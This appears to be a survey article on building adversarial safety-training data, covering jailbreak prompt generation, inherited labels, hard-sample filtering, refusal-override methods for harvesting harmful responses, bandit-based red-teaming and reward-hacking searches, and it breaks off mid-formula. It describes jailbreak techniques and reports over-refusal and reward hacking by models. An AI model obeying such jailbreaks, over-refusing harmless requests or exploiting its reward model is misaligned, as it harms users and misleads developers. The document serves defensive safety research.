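# Generating adversarial training data for safety and reward models with jailbreak prompts and hard-sample filtering

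## Why safety training needs failures that ordinary data rarely contains

Adversarial training data for language models consists of examples that developers obtain by attacking their own models. A large language model first learns to continue text from a very broad collection of writing. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and, in safety training, to refuse requests for harmful help. Users try to get around this training with jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model do what it was trained to refuse. Common techniques include role-play, translation and fictional framing. Developers also write such prompts, or have another model write them. They collect the bad responses, discard the cases their model already handles, and train on the rest. The model under attack is called the target model, and it may differ from the model that later learns from the data.

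*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which the model's answer changes with the surface of the prompt even though the harmful intent stays the same. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) divide such a prompt into an exploit (the wording that gets past the model's training) and a payload (the harmful request). Because the two parts can be separated, a developer with a stock of each can combine them into new prompts.

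### What one training example looks like

Three kinds of model learn from this data. The first is the chat model, which users talk to and which should refuse harmful requests. Each of its training examples pairs a prompt with the response the developer wants. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers usually mask the prompt during this training, so that the model learns to produce the response rather than imitate the user. For a jailbreak prompt, the desired response is often the refusal that the model already gives to the undisguised request, but it can be more than a bare refusal. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) distinguishes requests that call for helpline information, a refusal with a brief explanation, or an answer to only the harmless part.

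A chat model could satisfy every example of this sort by refusing everything. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and developers guard against it with adversarial benign prompts, which look like jailbreaks but ask for something harmless. WildJailbreak, the dataset of 262,000 prompt-response pairs that accompanies *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), therefore contains harmful and harmless requests, each in a plain and a disguised version.

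A guard model is a classifier that runs alongside the chat model and labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), each example is a piece of dialogue with a safety label (safe, unsafe or, in between, controversial) and a category such as non-violent illegal acts. Examples that label a response also record whether it is a refusal. The team assembled over 1.19 million examples, about 41% prompts and 59% responses. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) use records that also include a written justification for the label to build a guard model in commercial service. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) label the whole exchange, because an answer in code words can seem harmless without the question.

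A reward model scores responses, and its developer uses the scores to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. The reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. For a jailbreak prompt, the chosen response typically refuses and the rejected one complies.

The usual way to turn such pairs into scores comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons. It gives each item a hidden strength p greater than zero, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If one writes each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, that probability becomes sigmoid(r_i − r_j). The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Training looks for scores that make the labels as probable as possible,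 which for a single pair means minimising the loss that *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives as the standard one:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss function subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score, converts the difference into the probability that the chosen response wins, and penalises the model more the lower that probability is. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2 points. Each pair shifts the scores in proportion to one minus the probability, so the model learns almost nothing from a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

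The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so a reward model trained with it cannot learn from a refusal alone. The refusal must be paired with a worse response. If both responses in every pair are refusals, the model may learn which refusal reads better, but no pair is labeled according to which response is safer.

Some developers have replaced this kind of reward model but still need bad responses. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a generative reward model, a language model that reads a conversation and two candidate responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, then scores each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. The company cites evidence that such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models. It built a larger one for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) after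 observing that more capable chat models exploit weaknesses in the reward model more often. The generative model still compares two responses to the same prompt, so someone has to supply the worse one.

### Two shortages

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests produces few unsafe responses to train on. *From Threat to Tool* (Chae, Jin and Kim, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, gave harmful responses an average of 2.15% of the time across four benchmarks of harmful requests. This was the rate before applying a method that overrides refusals as the model generates them. At that rate, a developer would have to sample about 46,500 responses to get 1,000 harmful ones to use as rejected examples. The real yield may be lower, since the sixteen separate rates in the paper's results (four benchmarks, four judges) average about 1.1%.

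That figure is for one model, however. The same paper gives 4.69% for Qwen2.5-7B and 26.76% for Mistral-7B, so a developer willing to use another model's bad responses can find them more easily. The Qwen Team did roughly this for its guard model. Because safety-trained models "rarely generate unsafe output", it used base models, which have not had instruction or safety training. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) reports the same problem and solution, with a guard model checking the base model's outputs until 1,000 unsafe ones had accumulated. A likely drawback is that text from a base model need not resemble what the safety-trained model writes when it fails, and those failures are the ones its developer most wants to correct.

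Prompts that draw harmful responses are also scarce in ordinary chatbot logs. For *WildTeaming at Scale*, researchers searched two public logs, LMSYS-1M and WildChat. They took the single-turn conversations that an OpenAI moderation tool had flagged, ran the prompts through a lightly safety-trained model, and kept the 16,850 that drew a harmful response. The two logs contain 1,000,000 and 990,372 conversations, according to *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), so the prompts kept amount to less than 1% of the number of conversations. The true share could be higher, because the search skipped longer conversations and moderation tools miss some harmful prompts.

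Nobody seems to have a clean count of jailbreak attempts in ordinary traffic. Creo and colleagues class about 95% of 2.2 million conversations as normal, but they sort by a toxicity score, so a politely disguised request passes as normal and a crude insult can count as an attempted jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report that their classifiers flagged 0.05% of production traffic, but these classifiers detect only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some of the flags will be false alarms. We can conclude little from these figures except that the share is small. Companies hold much larger logs, but privacy restrictions prevent outside researchers from using them. Piet and colleagues had to take their 3,900 jailbreaks from collections of known attacks and used WildChat for harmless queries.

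Older safety datasets do not fill this gap either. WildTeaming found an average of about 6.3 distinct techniques per prompt in the attacks from the chat logs, compared with 1.8 to 2.1 in samples from three public safety-training datasets. A model trained on those datasets learns mainly to refuse harmful requests that look harmful.

### Why the gaps exist

In 2023, safety failures in language models were easy to find with jailbreak prompts. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests drawn from the two companies' own safety evaluations. When asked plainly, GPT-4 gave a bad response to one of the 32 requests and Claude to none. Combining several simple jailbreak techniques raised those rates to 94% and 81%.

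These are attack success rates, meaning the share of attack prompts that draw a harmful response according to a stated judge. Rates from different papers are seldom comparable because the judges use different criteria. Wei and colleagues labelled responses by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, accurate or not. The WildTeaming group used a classifier that decides whether the response sufficiently addresses the harmful request. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) checks only whether the model refused, while Cunningham and colleagues required at least half the rubric score that an unguarded model achieves.

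Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for the gaps, one of which they called competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can put these aims in conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or producing an unlikely continuation. In one attack, the researchers created this conflict with instructions about the form of the answer, and GPT-4 gave bad responses to 25% of the requests. When they reversed the instructions and kept the requests the same, the rate fell to zero, which is decent evidence that the conflict, rather than the extra text alone, caused the bad responses.

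The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a far wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it can understand some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. Encoded text was the paper's clearest case. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, mostly failed to understand encoded requests and gave a bad response to 3% of them. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it could read them, and it gave a bad response to 34%.

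The two explanations have different implications for adversarial data. If safety training fails because it doesn't cover certain kinds of prompts, the obvious remedy is to add examples of them, at least for those kinds. If it fails because of a conflict built into the training objective, more examples may shift the balance without removing the conflict, and Wei and colleagues doubted that data and scale alone would resolve it. Claude v1.3 was one example. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and a popular role-play attack that worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 worked on none with Claude. Yet for every one of the 32 requests, some other attack in the researchers' collection succeeded. Claude also refused a harmless control request framed as role-play, so it had apparently learned to avoid the framing as well as the harm.

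Both models are long out of date, and defences have improved. In more than 1,700 hours of testing against the latest system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, no attacker found a single jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. But that system relies on guard models placed around the chat model, so the result is little evidence of how much the chat model's own refusals have improved.

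### One example from seed to training set

A mild example from Wei and colleagues can show how a developer turns such a gap into data. The seed request asks which tools a person needs to cut down a stop sign. The target model refuses it, so training on it unchanged would improve the model little.

A person or a model then writes a disguised version, for instance by putting the question into a short story. The payload has not changed, so the new prompt can inherit the label "harmful" from its seed. Ming and colleagues label their rewritten requests this way and then check each one, which is sensible because rewriting can remove the harmful part.

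Next, the developer sends the disguised prompt to the target model and samples several responses, called rollouts. Suppose the model refuses in five of eight rollouts and lists tools in the other three. A judge, often a guard model, labels each rollout and marks those three as harmful, so the prompt's harmful rate (the share of rollouts judged harmful) is three in eight. A developer who only wants to train a guard model on prompts can skip this step, since the prompt and its label already make a training example.

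The developer then checks difficulty. A hard sample is an item that a specified model always or often gets wrong, so the same story may be hard for one chat model and not another. If the model had refused in all eight rollouts, the developer would probably have dropped the prompt. At three in eight, the prompt may stay, depending on the threshold. For a guard model, getting an item wrong means giving it the wrong label. Ming and colleagues use the deployed guard model itself to judge difficulty, so that its mistakes shape the next training set.

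A prompt that passes enters the training set in a form that depends on which model will learn from it.

| Model in training | What it receives | What it should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | The stop-sign story | To reply with a refusal, perhaps with a brief explanation |
| Guard model | The story, alone or with a response | To label it unsafe, category non-violent illegal acts |
| Reward model | The story, one refusal and one list of tools | To score the refusal above the list |

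The developer would also want an adversarial benign prompt, such as a story in which a road crew asks what it needs to replace a damaged sign. The chat model should answer, the guard model should label the prompt safe, and the reward model should score a helpful answer above a refusal. Without such examples, the story form alone would predict the label, and a model could learn to treat stories as unsafe.

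After training, the developer attacks the model again, because prompts that worked on the old version may fail on the new one and new weaknesses may have appeared. Ming and colleagues put their guard model through six such rounds in production, with about 4,000 newly generated examples in each.

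## How hostile prompts are written and labelled

Much of the public data for training models against jailbreaks comes from one procedure, which *WildTeaming at Scale* introduced in 2024 together with the WildJailbreak dataset. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) takes 48,429 of its 69,454 public harmful requests from WildJailbreak, and *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) uses the dataset to train and test a detector. Any flaw in the procedure can therefore affect many later models.

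### From seed request to labelled prompt

WildTeaming used GPT-4 to write plain harmful requests as seeds in 13 risk categories, including fraud, hate speech and false information, giving it five hand-picked examples per category. WildTeaming then removed near-copies by looking for overlapping word sequences and used a classifier to remove harmless requests, which left 50,050 seeds. GPT-3.5 wrote a refusal for each one, under instructions to warn the user and suggest alternatives where possible.

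To find ways of disguising the seeds, the researchers read about 200 of the 16,850 prompts they had kept from public chat logs and described 35 techniques. GPT-4 then went through the whole collection, extracted the plain request under each prompt, and listed every technique it found, known or new, with a definition. This produced 105,438 entries, many of which repeated the same technique, often under different names. To merge them, the researchers turned each definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and grouped the definitions that lay close enough into 5,688 clusters. Role-play and fictional settings are among the most common techniques, while less familiar ones include humour and content warnings.

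A language model then rewrites each seed using a random selection of techniques. For WildJailbreak, GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral-8x7B rewrote the seeds using two to seven techniques each time, since two models produce more varied prompts than one. The techniques came only from the 500 most frequent clusters, so techniques from the more than 5,000 rarer clusters entered the training set only if a rewriting model added them without being told to.

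Rewriting a prompt can lose the original request, so two filters check the result. One is a natural language inference classifier, which estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. A rewrite passes if the combined probability of "implies" and "neither" is at least 0.9. This rule can accept a prompt on a different subject, as long as it doesn't contradict the original request. *D-Judge* (2026), which rewrites model responses rather than prompts, uses a stricter rule and keeps a rewrite only if each version implies the other. That rule would reject almost every disguised prompt, because a bare request does not imply the story built around it.

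The other filter is a harmfulness classifier, which removes rewrites that seem to pose little risk. In attacks on the open model Vicuna-7B, the two filters together cut the average number of attempts needed for a success from 3.64 to 2.46, while the share of requests that eventually succeeded stayed at 95.1%. The filters evidently remove many prompts that would have failed, though this experiment did not measure whether the labels were right.

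The researchers also removed some prompts with stock openings, but the phrase "you are a" still occurs 15,371 times in the 82,728 disguised harmful prompts.

Labelling takes almost no work because the rewritten prompt inherits the label "harmful" from its seed, along with the refusal that GPT-3.5 wrote for the seed. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* does the same, but with the trained model's own refusals. Neither the label nor the refusal depends on whether the disguise works, and WildTeaming did not require a training prompt to succeed against any target model. It filtered its test set more strictly, starting with about 12,000 candidates, keeping those that broke at least one of several weak models, and ending up with 2,000 prompts.

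### Harmless prompts in hostile form

Adversarial benign prompts keep a model from treating the disguise itself as a sign of harm. They are made by the same process, but from harmless requests. For WildJailbreak, GPT-4 first wrote 50,050 undisguised harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse. Some use alarming words in an innocent sense, such as a question about exterminating household pests, and others deal with a sensitive subject for a legitimate purpose. The same two rewriting models then disguised them with techniques from the same collection. This time the researchers kept only the rewrites that the harmfulness classifier rated low-risk.

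| Type of prompt | Number | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | Refusal written by GPT-3.5 |
| Plain benign | 50,050 | Answer written by GPT-3.5 |
| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | Refusal copied from the plain seed |
| Adversarial benign | 78,706 | GPT-3.5's response to the disguised prompt |

The two adversarial parts are similar but not identical. "You are a" is common in both, so it does little to distinguish them, but "I want you" occurs 9,141 times in the harmful part and 3,424 times in the harmless one, or about two and a half times as often per prompt. A model could learn such cues instead of what makes a request harmful. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* avoids this by putting the same wrapper around a harmful request and a harmless one, so that only the request differs. The resulting prompts are less varied because the wrappers are fixed templates and encodings.

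In *DACE* (2026), an attacker model rewrites a harmless seed prompt so that it looks suspicious and the defending model might wrongly refuse it or label it harmful. This is one half of a system in which the attacker and defender improve against each other.

The desired response to a harmless prompt can also be wrong, because the model that writes it may refuse. *WildTeaming at Scale* fed its disguised harmless prompts to GPT-3.5 and describes no check for refusals. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) checks for them by sampling four rollouts per prompt from the model in training and keeping the prompt if at least one rollout answers it. The guard model from *WildGuard* (2024) judges the rollouts. Its own 86,759 training items also mix plain and adversarial prompts, both harmful and benign.

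An 8-billion-parameter model refused in 17.5% of these rollouts, and the check kept 91% of the prompts. About 9% drew four refusals in a row and were discarded, whereas only about one in a thousand would have done so if every prompt had the same 17.5% chance of refusal. Refusals are therefore concentrated on particular prompts, and the discarded ones account for roughly half of all refusals. The model over-refuses most consistently on these prompts, although a few of them may not be harmless.

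### What each type of prompt contributes

To test whether all four types are necessary, WildTeaming fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a base model from Meta, on about 300,000 general examples and 200,000 from WildJailbreak, 50,000 of each type. It then trained further versions with some types left out. In the table below, the three middle columns give attack success rates, and the last column gives the share of adversarial benign prompts that the model refused.

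| Safety data | Plain harmful requests | WildJailbreak test attacks | Older human-written jailbreaks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |

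Training on plain examples taught the model to refuse plain requests but helped much less against disguised ones. After training on disguised examples, the model resisted disguised requests but still complied with one in five plain ones, even though each disguised example contained a plain request.

When trained without benign examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts in hostile form. It was also more vulnerable to jailbreaks from other sources, which succeeded 44.3% of the time after training on adversarial harmful prompts alone and 16.0% of the time when their benign counterparts were included. This is plausibly because the first model had learned to recognize the style of WildTeaming's disguises, which older jailbreaks don't share.

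The 1.7% in the second row makes the dataset look somewhat better than it is, because the test attacks use new seed requests but draw on the same set of techniques and the same rewriting procedure as the training data. The 14.0% for older jailbreaks is better evidence, though these were well-known templates by 2024.

Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples to 150,000 general ones made the model noticeably safer, but it took up to 60,000 to make more than 95% of responses satisfactory, counting both refusals of harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones.

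### Three ways of choosing what to generate

WildTeaming combines seeds and techniques at random. To measure whether this finds varied attacks, the researchers gave each method 30 attempts per request and recorded the share of requests for which it found at least one successful attack, at least two different ones, and so on up to five. Two attacks counted as different if their embeddings had a similarity below 0.75. The diversity score is the average of the five shares, so a method that found exactly one attack for every request would score 20%.

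On a 2023 version of GPT-4, WildTeaming's random combinations of techniques eventually produced a successful attack for 79.9% of requests, with a diversity score of 60.1%. Another method, in which a model repeatedly revises a single attack, succeeded for almost as many requests (78.6%) but had a diversity score of only 44.9%. Every WildTeaming attack in this comparison also included one fixed technique known to be effective, so the results don't reflect random choice alone. Without that technique, WildTeaming's diversity score on Vicuna-7B fell from 86.8% to 80.5%.

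Choosing combinations at random makes no use of what has already worked, which wastes attempts when the target model refuses most attacks. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, calculate that there are more than 8 trillion ways to choose one seed and two techniques from WildTeaming's collection. Their system, developed at Capital One, searches these combinations with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that uses descriptions of the options to make repeated choices and receives a result only for the option chosen each time.

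Each attempt begins with 500 random combinations. A small neural network reads their embeddings and estimates how likely each one is to succeed, and the algorithm also computes how uncertain that estimate is. It then draws a score for each combination from a normal distribution:

score ~ N(μ, σ²)

Here μ is the estimated success and σ² is the uncertainty. The combination with the highest score goes to an attacker model, which writes the prompt. The target model responds, a guard model judges the exchange, and the network updates its estimates. Because the network works with embeddings, a success with one request about fraud raises the estimate for similar requests. Unfamiliar combinations have a wide distribution and sometimes draw a high score by chance, so the system continues to explore. A single setting controls how much it explores. Zymet and colleagues tested an exploratory version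 and one that concentrated on what had already worked.

The third approach does not select from a list at all. Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, present IMAGINE, which trains models to write prompts in regions of embedding space that earlier prompts left empty. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 600 pairs of plain and disguised requests, so that it learned to conceal intent. They then trained six copies of it one after another. The main part of the training loss compares two averages:

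contrastive loss = (mean squared distance among the new prompts) − (mean squared distance from the new prompts to earlier ones)

Minimising this loss makes each copy write prompts that are close to one another and far from those of earlier copies. Nonsense would also score well on distance alone, so the loss includes two more terms, one to keep the prompts on the seed's topic and another to keep them closer to harmful instructions than to harmless ones.

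The next table compares the three approaches as far as the published figures allow. In the first three rows, the target is Llama-3-70B, attacked 10,000 times. Similarity is the average similarity between the embeddings of successful attacks, so a lower number means more variety.

| Way of choosing | Success rate per attempt | Successful attacks | Distinct seeds among them | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
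| Random combination | 8.8% | 876 | 864 | 0.262 |
| Bandit, exploratory | 15.5% | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Bandit, concentrating on successes | 45.0% | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.352 |
| IMAGINE (on a smaller Llama 3.1 model) | 10% | not reported | not reported | plots only |

The concentrating bandit found five times as many successful attacks as random combination, but from only slightly more seeds. It averaged more than four successful attacks per seed, compared with about one for random combination. A training set built this way would contain many versions of the same requests, although the disguises still varied widely. The exploratory version looks like the better source of broad training data, since it found attacks from about 50% more seeds than random combination with no real loss of variety. This is a guess, because Zymet and colleagues measured the attacks but not the effect of training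 on them.

The success rates in the table are far below those in *WildTeaming at Scale*, mainly because the table measures success per attempt rather than per request. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports a successful attack for 95.0% of requests on Mistral-7B, after 2.37 attempts on average. Zymet and colleagues found that their version of random combination succeeded in 25.2% of attempts on a Mistral-7B model. They also used one technique per prompt and a different judge, and they did not filter out low-risk rewrites because WildTeaming's filter relied on an in-house classifier.

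IMAGINE shows the diversity of its prompts only in two-dimensional plots of their embeddings, which can't be compared with a similarity score. The prompts are weak attacks, with success rates of 20% on Qwen2.5, 10% on Llama 3.1 and 8% on Llama 3.2. Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the data would be of little use to an attacker.

Weak attacks can still be useful for training. After Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on 3,000 IMAGINE examples, four of five published attacks each succeeded at most 6% of the time, including one that had succeeded 76% of the time before. The strongest attack's success rate fell only from 100% to 78%, whereas training on any of three existing safety datasets lowered it to 24–30%. Adding IMAGINE examples to those datasets lowered it further, to 10–14%, but for one of the three datasets, adding simple rewrites of harmful requests worked equally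 well. On Qwen2.5, the same attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with every combination. All the reported rates are multiples of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 test prompts per result, so small differences mean little.

### When the inherited label is wrong

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* states the assumption behind all this labelling, which is that a request is as harmful inside a wrapper as outside it. That is reasonable when the wrapper leaves the request untouched, but less so when a language model rewrites the whole prompt, because the request can change.

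A rewrite of the seed about cutting down a stop sign might describe a teenager who dislikes the sign outside his house and ask how the story should end. It keeps the sign and the teenager but no longer asks about tools. *WildTeaming at Scale* includes a similar sample attack, in which a request for destructive software becomes a request for a story about mischievous creatures living in a computer.

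In that case, the harmless rewrite inherits the label "harmful" and a refusal. Training on it teaches a chat model to refuse a harmless story, a guard model to flag one, and a reward model to score a refusal above a good answer. A rewrite may also keep its harmful intent but change the subject. The label is then still correct, but the copied refusal addresses a question the user did not ask.

Labelling a harmful prompt as benign may be more dangerous than the reverse. If rewriting adds something harmful to a benign seed, the new prompt keeps the seed's "benign" label, and the training set may then contain a harmful answer as the desired response.

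WildJailbreak relies mainly on its harmfulness classifier to guard against both errors, but the classifier also makes mistakes. GPT-4 labelled the classifier's training prompts, judging each one four times under different instructions, and the researchers kept only prompts with unanimous verdicts. The classifier matched human labels on about 90% of plain prompts and 81% of adversarial ones. The test covered only prompts on which at least two annotators agreed, so the classifier is probably less accurate on ambiguous prompts.

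Suppose 10 of every 100 rewrites of harmful seeds have become harmless, and the classifier labels 81% of each kind correctly. The filter then keeps about 2 of the 10 harmless rewrites and 73 of the 90 harmful ones, which lowers the share of wrong labels from 10% to about 2.5%. It also discards 17 correctly labelled prompts. These losses are unlikely to be random, because the classifier is more likely to mistake a harmful prompt for low-risk when its intent is well hidden. The filter may therefore remove some of the best-disguised attacks, which a developer would most like to keep.

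Human relabelling of related data suggests that wrong labels are common. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had annotators review prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset behind the WildGuard guard model. They agreed with the original label for 72.5% of prompts, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful, and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. They changed 18.7% of adversarial prompts from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of plain ones. The paper attributes this difference to disguises hiding harmful intent from automated labellers more than from people.

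These figures don't give the error rate for inherited labels, because WildGuardMix also contains real conversations and prompts written by annotators, and some disagreements may reflect different ideas of what counts as harmful. The figures also include "uncertain" verdicts, counted as firm ones. Still, a dataset in which people dispute more than a quarter of the labels is an unreliable standard for deciding which examples a model gets wrong.

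A developer can catch some of these errors by sampling a response and comparing it with the original seed. WildTeaming's judge scored attacks this way, reading the response alongside the plain request rather than the disguised one. If the rewrite has become a harmless story, the response will not contain the harmful information, and the prompt fails the check. A developer learns little from this check when the target model refuses, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the hidden request was still harmful.

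## How bad responses are produced for reward models

A reward model learns from pairs of responses, so each hostile prompt needs a bad response as well as a refusal. Developers can produce the bad response by jailbreaking a model and keeping its harmful answer, which is clearly unsafe but may be easy for the reward model to recognise. They can also search for poor responses that the reward model scores too highly, though these may be clumsy rather than dangerous.

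### NVIDIA's safety pairs

An appendix to *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes the jailbreaking method in full. NVIDIA took harmful prompts from four public datasets, two covering harmful subjects in general and two focused on common jailbreak techniques. It added safe prompts from one of the general datasets, then produced a good and a bad response to each prompt.

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
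|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A safe reply, written with a safety instruction wrapped around the prompt | A harmful answer, obtained with a jailbreak template or by asking directly |
| Safe | An answer to the prompt as it stands | A refusal, written under an instruction to refuse |

The safe prompts are included to prevent over-refusal, since a reward model trained only on pairs favouring the refusal could learn to score any refusal above any answer.

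NVIDIA got harmful answers in two ways. It either put the request inside a jailbreak template, which is fixed wording that can disguise many different requests, or sent the plain request and used a moderation classifier to pick out the harmful answers.

Five open models wrote the responses. Filters then removed any chosen response that was unsafe and any rejected response that was neither harmful nor an over-refusal. For each prompt, NVIDIA drew one chosen and one rejected response at random from the remaining candidates.

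The draw is random, and the appendix describes no step in which a reward model scores the candidates, so a pair that the model would rank correctly without any training is as likely to be selected as one it would rank incorrectly. Easy pairs are probably common, because NVIDIA built its reward model from a 235-billion-parameter reasoning model, which should usually be able to distinguish a refusal from harmful instructions.

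The reward model learns from the pairs by writing out a judgement, which contains two helpfulness scores and a ranking, and receiving a reward for its accuracy. A ranking of 1 means that the first response is far better. NVIDIA computes the reward as follows:

reward = −10 × (1 if the format is wrong, otherwise 0) − |error in first score| − |error in second score| − |error in ranking|

If the correct scores are 5 and 1 and the correct ranking is 1, a judgement with scores of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2 is off by one on each number and gets a reward of −3. A perfect judgement gets 0. The model writes eight judgements of each pair, and training makes the better ones more likely. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that pair. The safety pairs have only the labels "chosen" and "rejected", and NVIDIA does not explain how it turned these into scores and rankings.

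NVIDIA filtered by difficulty elsewhere in the same project, dropping reinforcement-learning tasks that its model already solved every time. It also selected jailbreaks by difficulty for *Nemotron 3 Super*. An automated attacker revised harmful prompts to jailbreak an early version of the chat model, and NVIDIA kept the revised prompts that often succeeded. NVIDIA used these prompts to train the chat model. The data listed for the reward model consists of two public preference datasets and some newer human comparisons, with no mention of safety pairs. NVIDIA instead gave the reward model written principles to apply when judging responses on safety topics.

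The largest model in the family follows the same pattern. When NVIDIA collected prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads through a tool) for the chat model, it kept only the successful attacks. It describes no comparable selection for the reward model. NVIDIA evidently could find hard safety examples and used them mainly to train chat models.

### Taking the rejected response from a safety-trained model

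NVIDIA could use a bad response from whichever of its five generators produced one, but Chae and colleagues wanted both the refusal and the harmful answer to come from one particular safety-trained model. Their method, Refusal-Aware Adaptive Injection (RAAI), overrides the model's refusals without retraining it. The table gives average harmful rates over four benchmarks and four judges.

| Target model | Plain request | Jailbreak templates | RAAI |
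|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.15% | 1.89% | 61.04% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.69% | 41.99% | 58.50% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.76% | 59.03% | 59.68% |

The rise in the harmful response rate from 2.15% to 61.04% is for Llama alone. At the higher rate, a developer would need about 1,640 responses to collect 1,000 harmful ones, compared with about 46,500 before. The exact size of the rise is uncertain. The sixteen RAAI rates for Llama have a simple average of 68.9%, so the reported 61.04% must be a different kind of average or a mistake. The judges' estimates of Llama's harmful rate also differ, ranging from 43.75% to 63.12% on one benchmark.

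The published templates that Chae and colleagues tested (middle column) worked well on Mistral but were no better than a plain request on Llama. A developer who follows a template-based recipe like NVIDIA's will therefore collect most of the rejected responses from the models that are easiest to jailbreak.

To build training pairs, Chae and colleagues took 2,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's human preference dataset. They used the model's normal refusal as the chosen response and the harmful answer as the rejected one. They kept a pair only if a safety classifier classified the chosen response as safe and the rejected one as unsafe.

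They then trained chat models on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. The training method, SimPO, uses the chat model's own probability of writing a response as that response's score:

score = (β / number of tokens) × log-probability of the response

loss = −log sigmoid(score_chosen − score_rejected − γ)

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, β sets the scale of the scores, and γ is the margin by which the chosen response should outscore the rejected one. Apart from the margin, this is the Bradley-Terry loss with a different kind of score, so the results are indirectly relevant to reward models.

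Chae and colleagues also built pairs using three other methods of obtaining harmful responses. The next table shows the share of responses that were harmful after training, averaged over one test set from the same source as the training prompts and three from other sources. Alpaca is an older model with weak safeguards.

| Source of rejected responses | Alpaca | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 37.6% | 35.4% |
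| Jailbreak templates | 31.3% | 18.7% |
| Combining a safety-trained model with an untrained one | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Altering the model's internal representations | 12.2% | not tested |
| RAAI | 7.6% | 16.9% |

(Three of the averages printed in the paper are half a point lower than the ones here, which come from the individual test results.)

RAAI gave the best result on both models, and scores on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Part of its advantage may come from the number of training pairs, because an attack that succeeds less often produces fewer usable pairs from the same 2,000 prompts. The judge that measured the results is also one of two classifiers that Chae and colleagues name for filtering the training data, which would favour models that had learned that classifier's standard.

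The models in this experiment were easy to improve. Chae and colleagues left out Llama and Qwen because these already refused so reliably that further training would show little benefit. RAAI increased the supply of harmful responses most on Llama, but the study didn't include training Llama on them. The general tests also don't measure over-refusal, which is the most likely side effect because every pair favours a refusal.

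### Searching for responses that the reward model overrates

One classifier gives most of RAAI's harmful answers a harmfulness score close to the maximum. Chae and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the labels are clear. It may also be a weakness when training a reward model, since a capable one would already score such answers low and learn little from them.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) starts from the reward model's mistakes instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chat model learns to write responses that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad response, the chat model may learn to produce it, which is called reward hacking. The researchers, from NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed Adv-RM, a system that looks for such responses before RLHF begins.

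Adv-RM uses two reward models. R1 is the score from the model under attack, and R2 is the score from a second model that acts as a check. Both scores are on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A language model then learns, through reinforcement learning, to write responses that earn a high attack reward:

attack reward = R1 − λR2, if R1 is above the threshold T

attack reward = R1 − C, otherwise

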